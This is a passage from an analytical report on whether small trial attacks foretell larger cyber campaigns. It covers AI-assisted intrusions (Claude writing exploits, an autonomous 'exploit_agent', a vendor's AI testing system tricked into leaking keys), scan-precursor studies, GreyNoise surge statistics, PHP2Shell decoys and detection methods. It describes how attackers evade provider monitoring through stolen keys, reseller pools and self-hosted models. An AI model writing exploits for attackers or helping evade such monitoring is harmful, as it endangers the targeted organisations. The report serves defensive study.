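Providers can find that evidence hard to interpret because security researchers also look for flaws in equipment and test exploits on copies of it. Attackers and defenders make some of the same requests, and Anthropic now sends some of the riskier ones through a programme that verifies defenders. With GTG-10007, any warning came too late or went unrecognised. The group targeted about fifty organisations and obtained student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

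A French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 shortened the process by using Claude to write an exploit for the website software WordPress, set up a test lab and fix the exploit's errors, all in a single session. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites. Google has also seen actors use AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, which it takes as a sign that they want to make exploits more reliable before using them.

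GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group whose agents rebuilt malware that had been detected, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group kept testing after its operation had begun, including on malware already in use. A defender looking for a separate trial beforehand might not find one, because testing had become part of the operation's daily maintenance. However, each round of rebuilding gave Anthropic another chance to notice the group.

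The provider cannot see even this much when attackers run a model themselves. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects that a Chinese espionage group called UNC6508 ran freely downloadable models inside other organisations' cloud systems, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. The owners of those systems might notice that someone was using their computers, but would have to examine the activity closely to learn what the models were doing.

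### Thirty companies in four days

Even a trial that leaves evidence may give defenders very little time. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, attacked hotel booking and financial companies before turning to the AI industry. It tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its credentials, including working keys to several AI providers' models. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days with the same method, adapted slightly to each target.

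The first break-in served as a trial, whether or not the attacker planned it as one. Anthropic reports that the attacker used the vendor's keys immediately, so the break-in was also useful in itself. Anthropic doesn't say how much time passed between this break-in and the attacks on the other companies. The four days cover only the larger campaign.

Warnings could still have helped during those four days. The actor used the same infrastructure for the first attack and the later ones, so details from the first victim could have protected companies targeted later. The warnings would have needed to arrive within a day or two, and recipients would have had to act at once. Anthropic doesn't say whether any company received such a warning or how many of the thirty the actor broke into. The actor failed in its stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model.

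Google's September 2026 report describes an even faster case. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and gave an AI coding chatbot instructions for scanning targets and collecting credentials. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses by themselves, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses. The suspect built and ran the campaign in under six hours and obtained thousands of credentials.

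Neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberInsider mentions a trial on a few targets. If there was one, it took place within the same six hours as the mass theft. The targets had almost no chance to learn from one another. The owner of the cloud systems had an earlier chance to detect the intruder, who had to break in before building anything there. The published accounts don't specify how much earlier the break-in occurred.

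Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, points out that defence depends partly on how long attackers take to move from one task to the next. When a person reads the results of a test, corrects the tool and starts again, there are pauses in which someone might notice the activity. An agent doing the same work can remove most of those pauses. The trial may then be only a few minutes of failed attempts at the start of an attack.

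### An agent marked "pilot"

By November, Google had found an operation that seemed to run without people at any stage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes an exposed server on which Russian-speaking hackers kept a system called exploit_agent. The system compared popular web software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe nobody had done this before. In September, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

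*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in one of the system's files described its AI keys as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Attackers rarely leave such a direct hint that they consider something a trial. Yet the server also held data stolen from victims, apparently including French media, entertainment and education websites. "Pilot" might mean that the hackers were testing the system on a few real targets before expanding, or it might only refer to an early version of the software. Nobody has reported a larger follow-up campaign.

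Google could read the comment because the hackers had left their server exposed. The website owners would have seen only the attacks. Installing each update before the system produced a working exploit was the owners' most reliable protection, and it would have helped whether or not the attack was a pilot.

Defenders have less and less time to install updates. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its active exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws exploited before an update is available) in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

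These figures are only indirect evidence about pilots, because they measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws. No AI company has published a series of intervals between trials and larger attacks. Attackers also differ in pace. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes criminals in 2025 as optimising for immediate impact, while sophisticated spies tried to remain in networks for as long as possible. Spies who plan to stay for years still have time for a slow trial, even if criminals no longer want one.

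AI has also made failed attacks harder to interpret. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release, on 21 October 2026, of updates for two flaws in the programming language PHP. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. A failed attempt on a server may therefore be a pilot, or somebody trying out code that could never have worked. Investigators already struggled to interpret the failed requests in the Oracle case, and more attempts with broken code would make such evidence weaker.

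Speed can make attackers easier to notice. Google's analysts say that the frameworks now in use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. The same frameworks turn up in many attacks. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August. Google and its incident response unit Mandiant had published advice on it two weeks earlier, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). These warnings came about three months after the first known use, too late for the first victims, but they could still help organisations that attackers hadn't reached. A defender may therefore learn more from other attackers' earlier campaigns with the same tool than from a pilot campaign by the attacker who targets it.

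### Stolen keys and resellers

A provider that notices a suspicious test still has to find out who is behind it. Programs usually identify themselves to an AI provider with an API key, which works like a password. An attacker with a stolen key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the requests will appear in the provider's records under the owner's name. GTG-50029 ran its campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing its requests with the owners'. Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

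If an attacker runs a short trial with a stolen key, the provider may see only a few hours of unusual activity from an established customer. The key's owner is often more likely to notice, because it knows which requests its programs should send and pays for the others. But the owner may not recognise what the attacker was testing, and many companies have little reason to read their own AI traffic. The provider and the owner would need to compare what they know.

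Resellers pass many customers' requests through large pools of accounts, so an investigator who examines one account could find several organisations' activity mixed together. Resellers create some of these accounts with false identities or stolen cards. One pool that Alibaba used had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also seem to have carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

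A reseller's pool can also divide one organisation's test among many accounts. The Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. If 12,000 requests were spread evenly across that many accounts, each would send three or four, too few to look like a systematic test. Google found another Chinese group using a relay service that combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so each company might see only part of a test.

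Sometimes the person typing a request doesn't know which model will answer it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One of these customers was probably connected with China's military and was examining surveillance footage of a particular person. An investigator who attributed all the activity in those accounts to a single operator would have misunderstood both Moonshot and its customers.

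Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of reseller accounts before it acts, so that it can remove the whole group. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity. Google recommends analysing the network data of relay services, which is one of several ways to link accounts. These methods are more likely to catch a campaign that lasts weeks than a test that ends the same day. A provider that bans the first account it finds may stop a test sooner, but it warns the operators and may lose sight of their other accounts.

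### Who could have acted in time

The intervals are much harder to establish in these cases than for MOVEit or SolarWinds. When the companies give a time, it is usually how long the attack lasted.

| Case | Earlier sign | Known timing | Who could have acted before the larger operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of Claude's reasoning | Test of over 12,000 requests | No dates | Anthropic |
| AI-developed zero-day | Exploit ready for a planned mass attack | Google found it first, but gives no interval | Google and the tool's maker, who did act |
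| GTG-10007 | Exploits tested on laboratory copies | No dates for the tests | Anthropic |
| GTG-50020 | Break-in at one AI vendor | Later attacks took about four days | The vendor, and the providers whose keys it lost |
| Credential theft | Break-in at a cloud customer | Campaign built and run in under six hours | The cloud customer |
| exploit_agent | Comment containing the word "pilot" | No dates | Website owners, by installing updates quickly |

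The cases need different responses because the available time differs. A software maker needs to find the cause of a flaw, write an update and persuade customers to install it, which usually takes longer than four days. Companies can share an attacker's internet addresses and tools within four days if they already have a channel for doing so. In six hours, a security team may only have time to review the first alert, so only automatic defences are likely to help.

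Anthropic has put such defences on its most capable models. They block some requests immediately, including requests for ransomware or mass data theft, without first establishing whether the user is running a trial or a full attack. They can therefore stop a pilot that no analyst would have recognised, but they also block some legitimate work. They don't stop attackers who use models outside Anthropic's control, as the attackers in Google's two fastest cases may have been able to do. The credential thief used a chatbot that the published accounts don't name, and exploit_agent was connected to several models, some of which the hackers ran themselves.

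## Measurements of scanning before attacks

Case studies start with an operation that somebody has already found, so they can't show how often early activity isn't followed by an attack. Measuring that requires a record of all the traffic that reaches a computer. Researchers can get this record from decoy machines, which have no real users and mostly record probing.

### Two computers in Maryland

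Network services listen on numbered ports. A port scan finds which ports are open on a computer, and a vulnerability scan checks whether the computer has a particular exploitable flaw. Many security staff used to treat port scans as a sign of a coming attack. *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors* (Panjwani, Tan and colleagues, 2005) tested this belief by putting two target computers on a busy part of a network and recording what reached them for 48 days. The computers ran Windows 2000 and lacked fixes for 25 flaws that Microsoft had disclosed between 2000 and 2004, according to Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (2005).

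The researchers told the scans apart by their number of packets (small units of network data). Port scans almost always had 5 or fewer, and nearly all vulnerability scans had between 6 and 12. The researchers then linked a scan to an attack if both came from the same internet address and reached the same target.

*U of M Engineer to IT Admins* (2005), a University of Maryland press release, reported that port scans came before only about 5% of attacks and that more than half of attacks followed no scan of any kind. The underlying counts appear in an article that a reader quoted in a comment on *Are Port Scans Precursors to Attack?* (Schneier, 2005), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Of 760 attacking addresses, 28 had run a port scan and 381 had not. Most of the other 351 probably belong to the 39% of attacks that, according to Network Computing, followed both a port scan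 and a vulnerability scan.

| What the address did before attacking | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 381 | 50% |
| Port scan and vulnerability scan | About 296 | 39% |
| Port scan alone | 28 | 4% |
| Other, probably including vulnerability scans alone | About 55 | 7% |

The two approximate counts assume that the 39% applies to addresses as well as attacks. If it does, the well-known 5% covers only attackers who ran a port scan and nothing else. At least 324 of the 760 addresses (43%) had run a port scan before attacking, usually along with a vulnerability scan.

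These percentages all measure recall, the share of attacks that a scan preceded. A defender who has just seen a scan needs to know the precision, the share of scans that lead to an attack. One of Schneier's readers gave an example in which port scans came before five of 100 attacks. If there were only five scans, every one was a reliable warning, but if there were 1,000, 995 were false alarms. According to Network Computing, the paper called the combination of port and vulnerability scans from one address a "good indicator" of an attack from that address. Neither the article nor the press release gives the share of such scans that led to an attack.

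The method also misses attackers who change address. Someone who scans from one address and attacks from another appears in the data as a harmless scan and an attack without warning, which lowers both recall and precision. Another of Schneier's readers recalled a worm, a program that spreads by itself, whose makers scanned for vulnerable networks about two weeks before releasing it and built the results into its code. The attacks then came from infected machines, so matching addresses would not have linked them to the scan. Half of the attacks in Maryland followed no scan from the same address, but the same people may have scanned from other addresses before many of those attacks.

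Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that the researchers counted packets instead of reading them. The Slammer worm of 2003 fitted into a single packet, so they would have counted such an attack as a port scan. Schneier agreed that the analysis seemed too simple. Michel Cukier, one of the researchers, said in an InternetNews article republished by Datamation that choices made in setting up the experiment may have influenced the results, and that he would like to see it repeated elsewhere. His group later measured the time between scans and attacks and recorded a full year of malicious activity. Two unpatched Windows computers would attract mainly automated attacks on whatever was vulnerable, while an intruder who has picked one organisation has more reason to examine its systems first.

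### Surges before a new flaw

GreyNoise, which sells data from its sensors across the internet, studied probing of edge devices on a much larger scale. These devices, such as firewalls and remote-access systems, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. In 2025 GreyNoise reported on 216 spikes since September 2024 in hostile traffic aimed at particular edge technologies. A new vulnerability (CVE) in the same technology was disclosed within three weeks of 50% of the spikes and within six weeks of 80%.

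GreyNoise didn't need to match addresses, so attackers couldn't avoid being counted by changing theirs. But it counted a success whenever anyone probed a product and its maker then disclosed any new flaw in it, even though the people probing may have known nothing about that flaw.

Some of the traffic consisted of exploits for flaws dating back to 2017, which few large organisations would still have. In an interview for CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), Bob Rudis, GreyNoise's head of data science, suggested that the senders were checking which devices were online, so that they'd have an up-to-date list of targets when a new exploit was ready. He called this a hypothesis and said the study had found a correlation, not a cause.

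GreyNoise's second study covered 147.8 million sessions of traffic aimed at 18 makers of network equipment over 103 days, from 14 December 2025 to 27 March 2026, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops* reports 104 surges, of which 68 (65%) came before a new CVE from the same vendor. Cybersecurity Dive reports this share as "nearly two-thirds" within six weeks. About half of the surges came within three weeks of a disclosure.

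Cybersecurity Dive and SC Media also break the results down by type of activity. The numbers in brackets below are calculated from the percentages.

| Activity | Surges | Followed by a disclosure | Mean time before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 42 | 57% (24) | 12.1 days |
| Guessing passwords | 18 | 56% (10) | 7.8 days |
| Trying to run code remotely | 12 | 42% (5) | 9 days |

GreyNoise calls scanning the strongest early-warning signal. The order of the times makes sense if attackers first look for devices and later try to get in, but the groups are too small to rank the activities by reliability. If two more of the 12 attempts to run code had come before a disclosure, their rate would have been 58%, slightly higher than the rate for scanning.

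GreyNoise also found that the number of sessions was a better sign of a new flaw than the number of addresses. CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* quotes GreyNoise's advice not to expect a new flaw when only the number of addresses jumps.

GreyNoise, SC Media and Cybersecurity Dive report that the study found a median of 11 days between surge and disclosure, whereas CyberScoop reports nine. Both figures can be right. According to GreyNoise's summary, 33 of the 68 matched surges (49%) came within 10 days of the disclosure and 53 (78%) within 21 days. The median of all 68 must therefore be more than 10 days, which fits 11. The median of the 53 is the 27th shortest interval, which can't be longer than 10 days, so nine fits too. CyberScoop's figure probably describes those 53 surges, because it appears just after the three-week result.

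### Thirty-nine days before a Cisco flaw

GreyNoise's best-known example concerns a zero-day in a Cisco product that manages connections between an organisation's sites. Cisco disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-20127, on 25 February 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10. It led to an emergency directive from CISA and a joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. GreyNoise's sensors had recorded eight surges of traffic aimed at Cisco products, the first 39 days before the disclosure. Five came in the last 18 days before the disclosure, on 7, 16 (twice), 19 and 23 February. Over those five, sessions rose while the number of addresses fell by 81 to 95%. GreyNoise reads this as a shift from broad reconnaissance to a few operators concentrating on specific targets.

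We would expect that pattern if attackers were moving from probing to a pilot or an attack. But Cybersecurity Dive claims more than GreyNoise does when it describes exploitation of this particular flaw 39 days early. In its summary, GreyNoise says only that the traffic was aimed at Cisco, which sells many products with many older flaws. The sensors recorded the surges as they happened, but nobody could connect them with CVE-2026-20127 until Cisco disclosed the flaw.

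Other warnings were much shorter. A Fortinet zero-day with a severity score of 9.4 came with one day of warning. GreyNoise counted six surges between 37 and 3 days before a SonicWall flaw, the largest at 69 times the median volume.

### What chance alone would produce

Makers of network equipment disclose flaws so often that a disclosure will follow almost any date if one waits long enough. Suppose a vendor discloses flaws at random, on average once a month, regardless of what attackers are doing. The chance of at least one disclosure within t weeks is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of disclosures per week, here 12/52 or about 0.23. This gives 50% for three weeks and 75% for six. GreyNoise's 2025 figures for the same periods were 50% and 80%, so randomly chosen dates would have predicted this hypothetical vendor's disclosures almost as well.

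The dates would seem to predict releases even better if a vendor had a fixed monthly release day, because a release would follow about 69% of randomly chosen days within three weeks and all of them within six.

In the CyberWire interview, Rudis described matching spikes with later CVEs but didn't mention any comparison with random dates. GreyNoise dropped D-Link and Linksys, partly because attackers probe their products constantly. It also ignored products with so many CVEs that no signal stood out, which removed some of the easiest matches. But its report mostly covered technologies where the pattern had appeared, and choosing them after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

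The 2026 study compared its results with chance, and SC Media reports that disclosures followed surges within three weeks "36% more" often than they would have by chance. This probably means 36% more in relative terms, in which case chance alone would account for about 39 of the 53 successes, leaving about 14 above chance. The wording could also mean 36 percentage points, which would put chance at only 15%. That rate would fit vendors that each disclose a flaw about once every four months, which seems too seldom for companies like Cisco.

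The table compares both studies with three hypothetical cases in which surges are unrelated to disclosures. The second hypothetical case uses the rate implied by interpreting GreyNoise's chance figure as relative.

| | Within three weeks | Within six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, 2025 (216 spikes) | 50% | 80% |
| GreyNoise, 2026 (104 surges) | 51% | 65% |
| Random disclosures, one a month on average | 50% | 75% |
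| Random disclosures, one every 6.4 weeks on average | 37% | 61% |
| Half the surges aimed at vendors averaging one disclosure every 11 days, half at vendors averaging one every 16 weeks | 51% | 65% |

Under the second set of assumptions, disclosures followed GreyNoise's surges clearly more often than expected by chance within three weeks (51% against 37%), but barely more often within six (65% against 61%). Any real signal would then lie mostly in the first three weeks. However, the last row reproduces both of the 2026 results without any signal, just by mixing vendors that disclose often with vendors that rarely do. That mix would also produce a median interval of about nine days among the matched surges. A fair test would therefore compare each vendor's disclosures after surges with its disclosures after randomly chosen dates.

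The number of surges also overstates how much evidence there is. The 2025 study linked its spikes to fewer than 30 CVEs, and the 68 matched surges in 2026 were matched to 33 CVEs. The eight Cisco surges count as eight successes, although they all precede one disclosure. If Cisco had published a few weeks later, several of them would have counted as failures.

GreyNoise says that "rigorous statistical testing" confirmed the pattern in 2026, and its summary lists the method as part of the full report. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, and its *Early warning* advertises a product based on it. Its founder, Andrew Morris, told CyberScoop that the pattern is "like clockwork now", but the report, as quoted by SC Media, describes its warning signs as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic". Independent researchers could check the pattern with other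 sensors. For example, *The CVE Wayback Machine*, by Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, used a cloud-based sensor network to model the life cycle of software flaws.

### A disclosure is not an attack

GreyNoise's "lead time" ends when a vendor discloses a flaw, but an attack may come earlier, later or never. GreyNoise (2026) cites a Mandiant estimate that exploitation now begins on average seven days before disclosure. If a flaw matched both that average and GreyNoise's median lead time of 11 days, the surge would come four days before the first attack. This is only a rough guide, because it combines a median with an average from a different set of flaws.

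A surge also doesn't identify the flaw, so customers don't know which part of the product to secure, and they can't test or install a patch until the vendor releases it. This limits their use of the 11 days, which GreyNoise says is long enough to brief managers, prepare a patch and secure exposed systems. Rudis's more practical advice is to turn on detailed logging that would be too expensive to run all year, and to warn operations staff that an urgent update may be coming. These steps waste little if the alarm is false, and the organisation could later check the extra logs for signs that someone had tested the flaw on its systems.

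### Decoys during PHP2Shell

In October 2026, decoys recorded early use of two flaws in PHP, which runs some 70% of websites. The flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers had planned to keep the details secret until they released updates at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but information leaked. Three groups of decoys recorded related activity before then.

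| Decoys | First related activity | Time before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17 October | Four days |
| OffSeq, a security company | 20 October, 21:57 UTC | About 16 hours |
| GreyNoise | 21 October, 08:36 UTC | About five hours |

*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's account of the first attempt. The attempt came from an address on a commercial anonymity network, which Amazon took as a sign of a malicious actor. Amazon didn't know how the sender had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. The sender could have been testing an exploit before wider use or trying out leaked information. Amazon doesn't report a later, larger attack by the same actor. It published the finding on 22 October, the day after the updates, so the four days didn't help anyone at the time.

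The differences between the decoys' records reflect the sensors as much as the attackers. Amazon saw one attempt on 17 October that OffSeq and GreyNoise didn't report. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a small group of decoys that recorded only nine source addresses in its first 48 hours. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts activity only from 21 October, so it couldn't have shown an earlier start.

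Attempts grew quickly after the updates came out. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, decoys and other sensors run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had logged over 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code to run.

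Some of this traffic came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under one operator's control (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). A botnet's operator can add a new exploit and try it everywhere at once, without a separate trial. GreyNoise's decoys recorded almost seven times as many attempts to use the flaws as reconnaissance sessions (209,276 to 30,163).

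Very few attempts succeeded. By 28 October, GreyNoise had confirmed two successes, both from the same address and both on decoys it had deliberately left vulnerable. The intruder's commands only contacted his own machine and then waited five seconds, which would tell him the exploit worked and do little else. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successes on his own decoys, but he had set them up to make the attack easy.

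Attack attempts had therefore increased without a similar increase in victims. SC Media UK found no widespread exploitation as of 26 October. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each withdrew a report of a successful attack. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Tsai relays one explanation, that the exploit depends on a particular arrangement of the server's memory and that other visitors' requests disturb this arrangement on a busy website. The emergency response may also have helped, since many sites installed the updates quickly or went offline until they could. The decoys can't be used to separate the two effects, because their owners deliberately left some of them unpatched.

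The outcome was different for a WordPress flaw fixed three months earlier, on 17 July 2026. *wp2shell in the Wild*, by the threat-data vendor ELLIO, reports that the first probe reached the company's decoys at 08:12 UTC the next morning and that mass exploitation began within 48 hours of the fix. ELLIO's 700 sensors logged about 11,500 sessions, far fewer than GreyNoise recorded for PHP2Shell. Heavy probing is therefore a poor guide to how much damage will follow, at least between flaws that differ in how easily attackers can exploit them.

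*Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), by the security company Dream, describes the most serious known use of PHP2Shell, in which an apparently Chinese campaign took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers developed their exploit in a laboratory, adapted it to particular versions of one vendor's firewall software and made lists of targets. They then concentrated on three servers in an environment connected with the US government. A decoy that imitates an ordinary website would probably have recorded none of this. Dream instead reconstructed the campaign from the attackers' scripts and logs, which it found on 25 October, after the break-ins.

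## Tests of systems that look for small campaigns

Almost everything that reaches a decoy is suspicious. Detection is harder on a working network or service, where a few hostile acts are mixed in with many ordinary ones. Researchers test detectors for these settings on past activity already labelled as hostile or innocent, and usually measure success by precision and recall. For pilot campaigns, the amount of activity needed to detect them matters just as much.

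### Four failed connections

That number is clearest in an old study of port scans, *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004). Ordinary visitors to a network usually know which machine they want, but scanners guess, so many of their attempts reach addresses where nothing answers. The detector follows each outside address and updates the odds that it belongs to a scanner every time the address tries a new machine. It uses sequential testing, which means it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way rather than after collecting a fixed amount of data.

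Suppose that 20% of an ordinary visitor's connections fail and 80% of a scanner's do. A scanner's connection is then four times as likely to fail (0.8 / 0.2), so each failure multiplies the odds that a visitor is a scanner by four, and each success divides them by four. After f failures and s successes, the odds are 4^(f − s) times what they were at the start.

Jung and colleagues wanted to catch 99% of scanners and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary visitors, which gives an alarm threshold of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Three failed attempts in a row multiply the prior odds that a visitor is a scanner by 64, which is below the threshold. A fourth raises the factor to 256 and triggers the alarm. If one of the early attempts succeeds, the alarm comes at the sixth attempt at the earliest. Four successes in a row clear the visitor. If scanners are very rare, an innocent explanation may still be more likely even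 after a factor of 256.

The researchers tested the detector on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. The table gives its results for the larger one, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, alongside those of Bro and Snort, two intrusion detection systems of the time. The laboratory had configured Bro to flag an address after it had tried to connect to 20 machines. Snort flagged an address that tried to connect to five machines within a minute.

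| Detector | Precision | Recall | Average number of machines tried before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 100% | 15% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 62% | 13% | 14.1 |

The difference in recall is less impressive than it looks, because Jung and colleagues had themselves labelled 692 of the 813 addresses that counted as scanners. They did so because most of the machines those addresses tried didn't respond. The new detector uses almost the same criterion, and the researchers admit that their argument is "nearly circular". Bro had identified the other 121 scanners, and the new detector found all of them too. The improvement in speed is better supported, because the new detector flagged those 121 scanners after they had tried an average of four machines, compared with 21 for Bro.

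Blocking scanners seems to have helped the Berkeley laboratory. Its staff reported that an attacker usually broke into a machine within a few hours when their blocking system failed, but took days or weeks when it worked. However, the new detector found almost 14,000 scanners in one day, and the laboratory couldn't block thousands of addresses a day.

A pilot may involve even fewer than four connections. Jung and colleagues left out every address that had tried fewer than four machines, since the detector could not have reached a decision about it. That removed about 91% of the 190,928 outside addresses seen at Berkeley. The detector also depends on failed connections. Clop's early commands reached working MOVEit servers, so those connections would have counted as evidence that the group was harmless. Networks have also changed since 2004. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network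 Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that machines and services on many networks now come and go, so an ordinary visitor's connections can fail too.

### Why evidence from unlinked accounts doesn't add up

Four failures from one address give a factor of 256. If four addresses have one failure each, each address has a factor of only four, which is weak evidence because an ordinary visitor's first attempt fails one time in five. A defender can multiply the four factors only if they have some reason to think that one person controls all four addresses. The same is true of accounts on a social network or an AI service.

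Adding up everyone's failures doesn't reveal a small scan. If 1,000 ordinary visitors each try one machine, about 200 attempts will fail, though that number typically varies by about 13 through chance. Four extra failures from a scanner would be too few to distinguish from this variation. With 100,000 visitors, the typical variation is about 126, so a scanner could cause ten times as many extra failures as it could among 1,000 visitors before they stood out.

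Defenders therefore need something that connects the accounts, such as a shared server, payment card or phrase, or a pattern of acting at the same moment. In the Lockheed Martin case, the link was a reused internet address. Jung and colleagues restricted their detector to single addresses and left combining many weak signals to future work. Much of the research on influence operations is about finding links between accounts.

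### Recognising campaigns that are already known

One possible link is the content of the posts. In *Content-based features predict social media influence operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) trained separate classifiers for each month and each campaign, then tested whether the classifiers could tell the campaign's posts from those of ordinary and politically active Americans. According to GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows*, the data covered 8,000 Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan troll accounts and 7.2 million posts from late 2015 to 2019. The classifiers used features such as a post's timing, its word count and whether it linked to a news site.

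The classifiers did well across countries, platforms and periods. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that mass-produced content has a recognisable signature, which lets investigators follow a campaign from month to month and from one set of accounts to another. The method could expose a pilot by an operator who has been caught before, such as a small test by the Internet Research Agency in a new country, but it is much less promising for a new operator. Princeton's school of public affairs noted that it works only if someone has already identified recent activity from a campaign (Princeton SPIA, 2020). The features that identify a campaign also change over time and differ between campaigns.

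Other early studies tried to apply models beyond the campaign they were trained on. Im and colleagues (2020) built a classifier for Russian trolls with a precision of 78.5%, so about one in five of the accounts it flagged were not trolls. They then used it to search for active trolls among accounts that had mentioned well-known journalists in late 2018. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023), in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, trained and tested models across Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, using indicators that weren't specific to any one of them.

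Such tests come closer to the problem of detecting an unknown operator's pilot, but they depend on lists of known operations. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, for example, judged detections against Twitter's own list of accounts from state-linked operations. A small trial that Twitter never noticed would not be on this list, so if a detector had flagged it, the researchers would have counted a false alarm.

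### Looking for coordination

Coordination detectors look for accounts that repeatedly share the same links, use the same hashtags or repost the same messages at nearly the same time, and they don't need earlier examples of a campaign. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) works out how large a group must be before anyone can find it this way.

Each pair of accounts gets a score for how close together in time the two acted on the same items, compared with what chance would produce. Scores average zero for independent accounts. The average score within a coordinated group is the strength of its signal. Finding a group of k accounts among n then means finding a small block of high scores in an n-by-n table.

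For small groups, the fast methods that Iannucci and colleagues analyse need a signal of at least √n / (k − 1). Searching every possible group would work with a weaker signal, but most datasets have too many combinations for this to be practical. No method is reliable below a still lower limit. The table applies their formulas, which are approximations for large populations, to groups hidden among 10,000 accounts.

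| Accounts in the group | Signal that fast methods need | Signal below which no method is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.3 |

Iannucci and colleagues also measured the signal in 26 known influence operations and found that it averaged between 0.4 and 3.4 across operations and types of activity, depending on how they defined chance. At these levels, fast methods could often find a group of 101 accounts among 10,000, but would almost always miss a group of 11. The strongest signals reached about 15, so a small group that acted in near-perfect unison might still stand out.

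The share of cases in the range where fast methods should work depends heavily on how chance is defined. A case is usually one type of activity in one operation. Under the loosest definition, an action could have happened at any time during the period studied. A stricter one accounts for viral posts, which attract many people at once. The share fell from 84% under the loosest definition to 36% under the strictest.

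Combining evidence from several types of activity can make a campaign easier to detect. If accounts coordinate equally strongly in four independent types, the signal needed in each is halved. Iannucci and colleagues examined seven types and found a smaller gain in practice, because the average pair of accounts that acted on the same items did so in only 1.34 of them. Each type also tended to involve a different part of the operation.

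The paper reports accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The detector's best result was a median of 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same messages. The best of 20 earlier methods scored 0.39 on the same operations. But the detector was given the number of accounts to look for, which an investigator searching for a pilot wouldn't know. Even in the cases that should have been easy, the median recall was between 34% and 38%. In the harder cases, the median F1 was at most 0.04.

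The detectors also found suspiciously close groups almost everywhere. Under one definition of chance, detection was impossible in theory in 51 cases. A search found a significantly close-knit group in 47 of them, but the median F1 was zero. Most of the accounts in such groups may be fans of the same singer or readers who react quickly to the news. A small cluster of accounts that act together is therefore weak evidence of a pilot unless something else connects them.

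None of these studies took a real campaign, removed most of its accounts and checked whether the detector could still find the rest. Iannucci and colleagues varied group size only in their mathematical analysis. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) tested detectors on 32 campaigns during periods when the campaigns' accounts were active, which may not include the start of each campaign. Researchers could use the same datasets to test detectors on only a campaign's first week, or only ten of its accounts, and report how much recall falls.

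### Forecasting intrusions from outside signals

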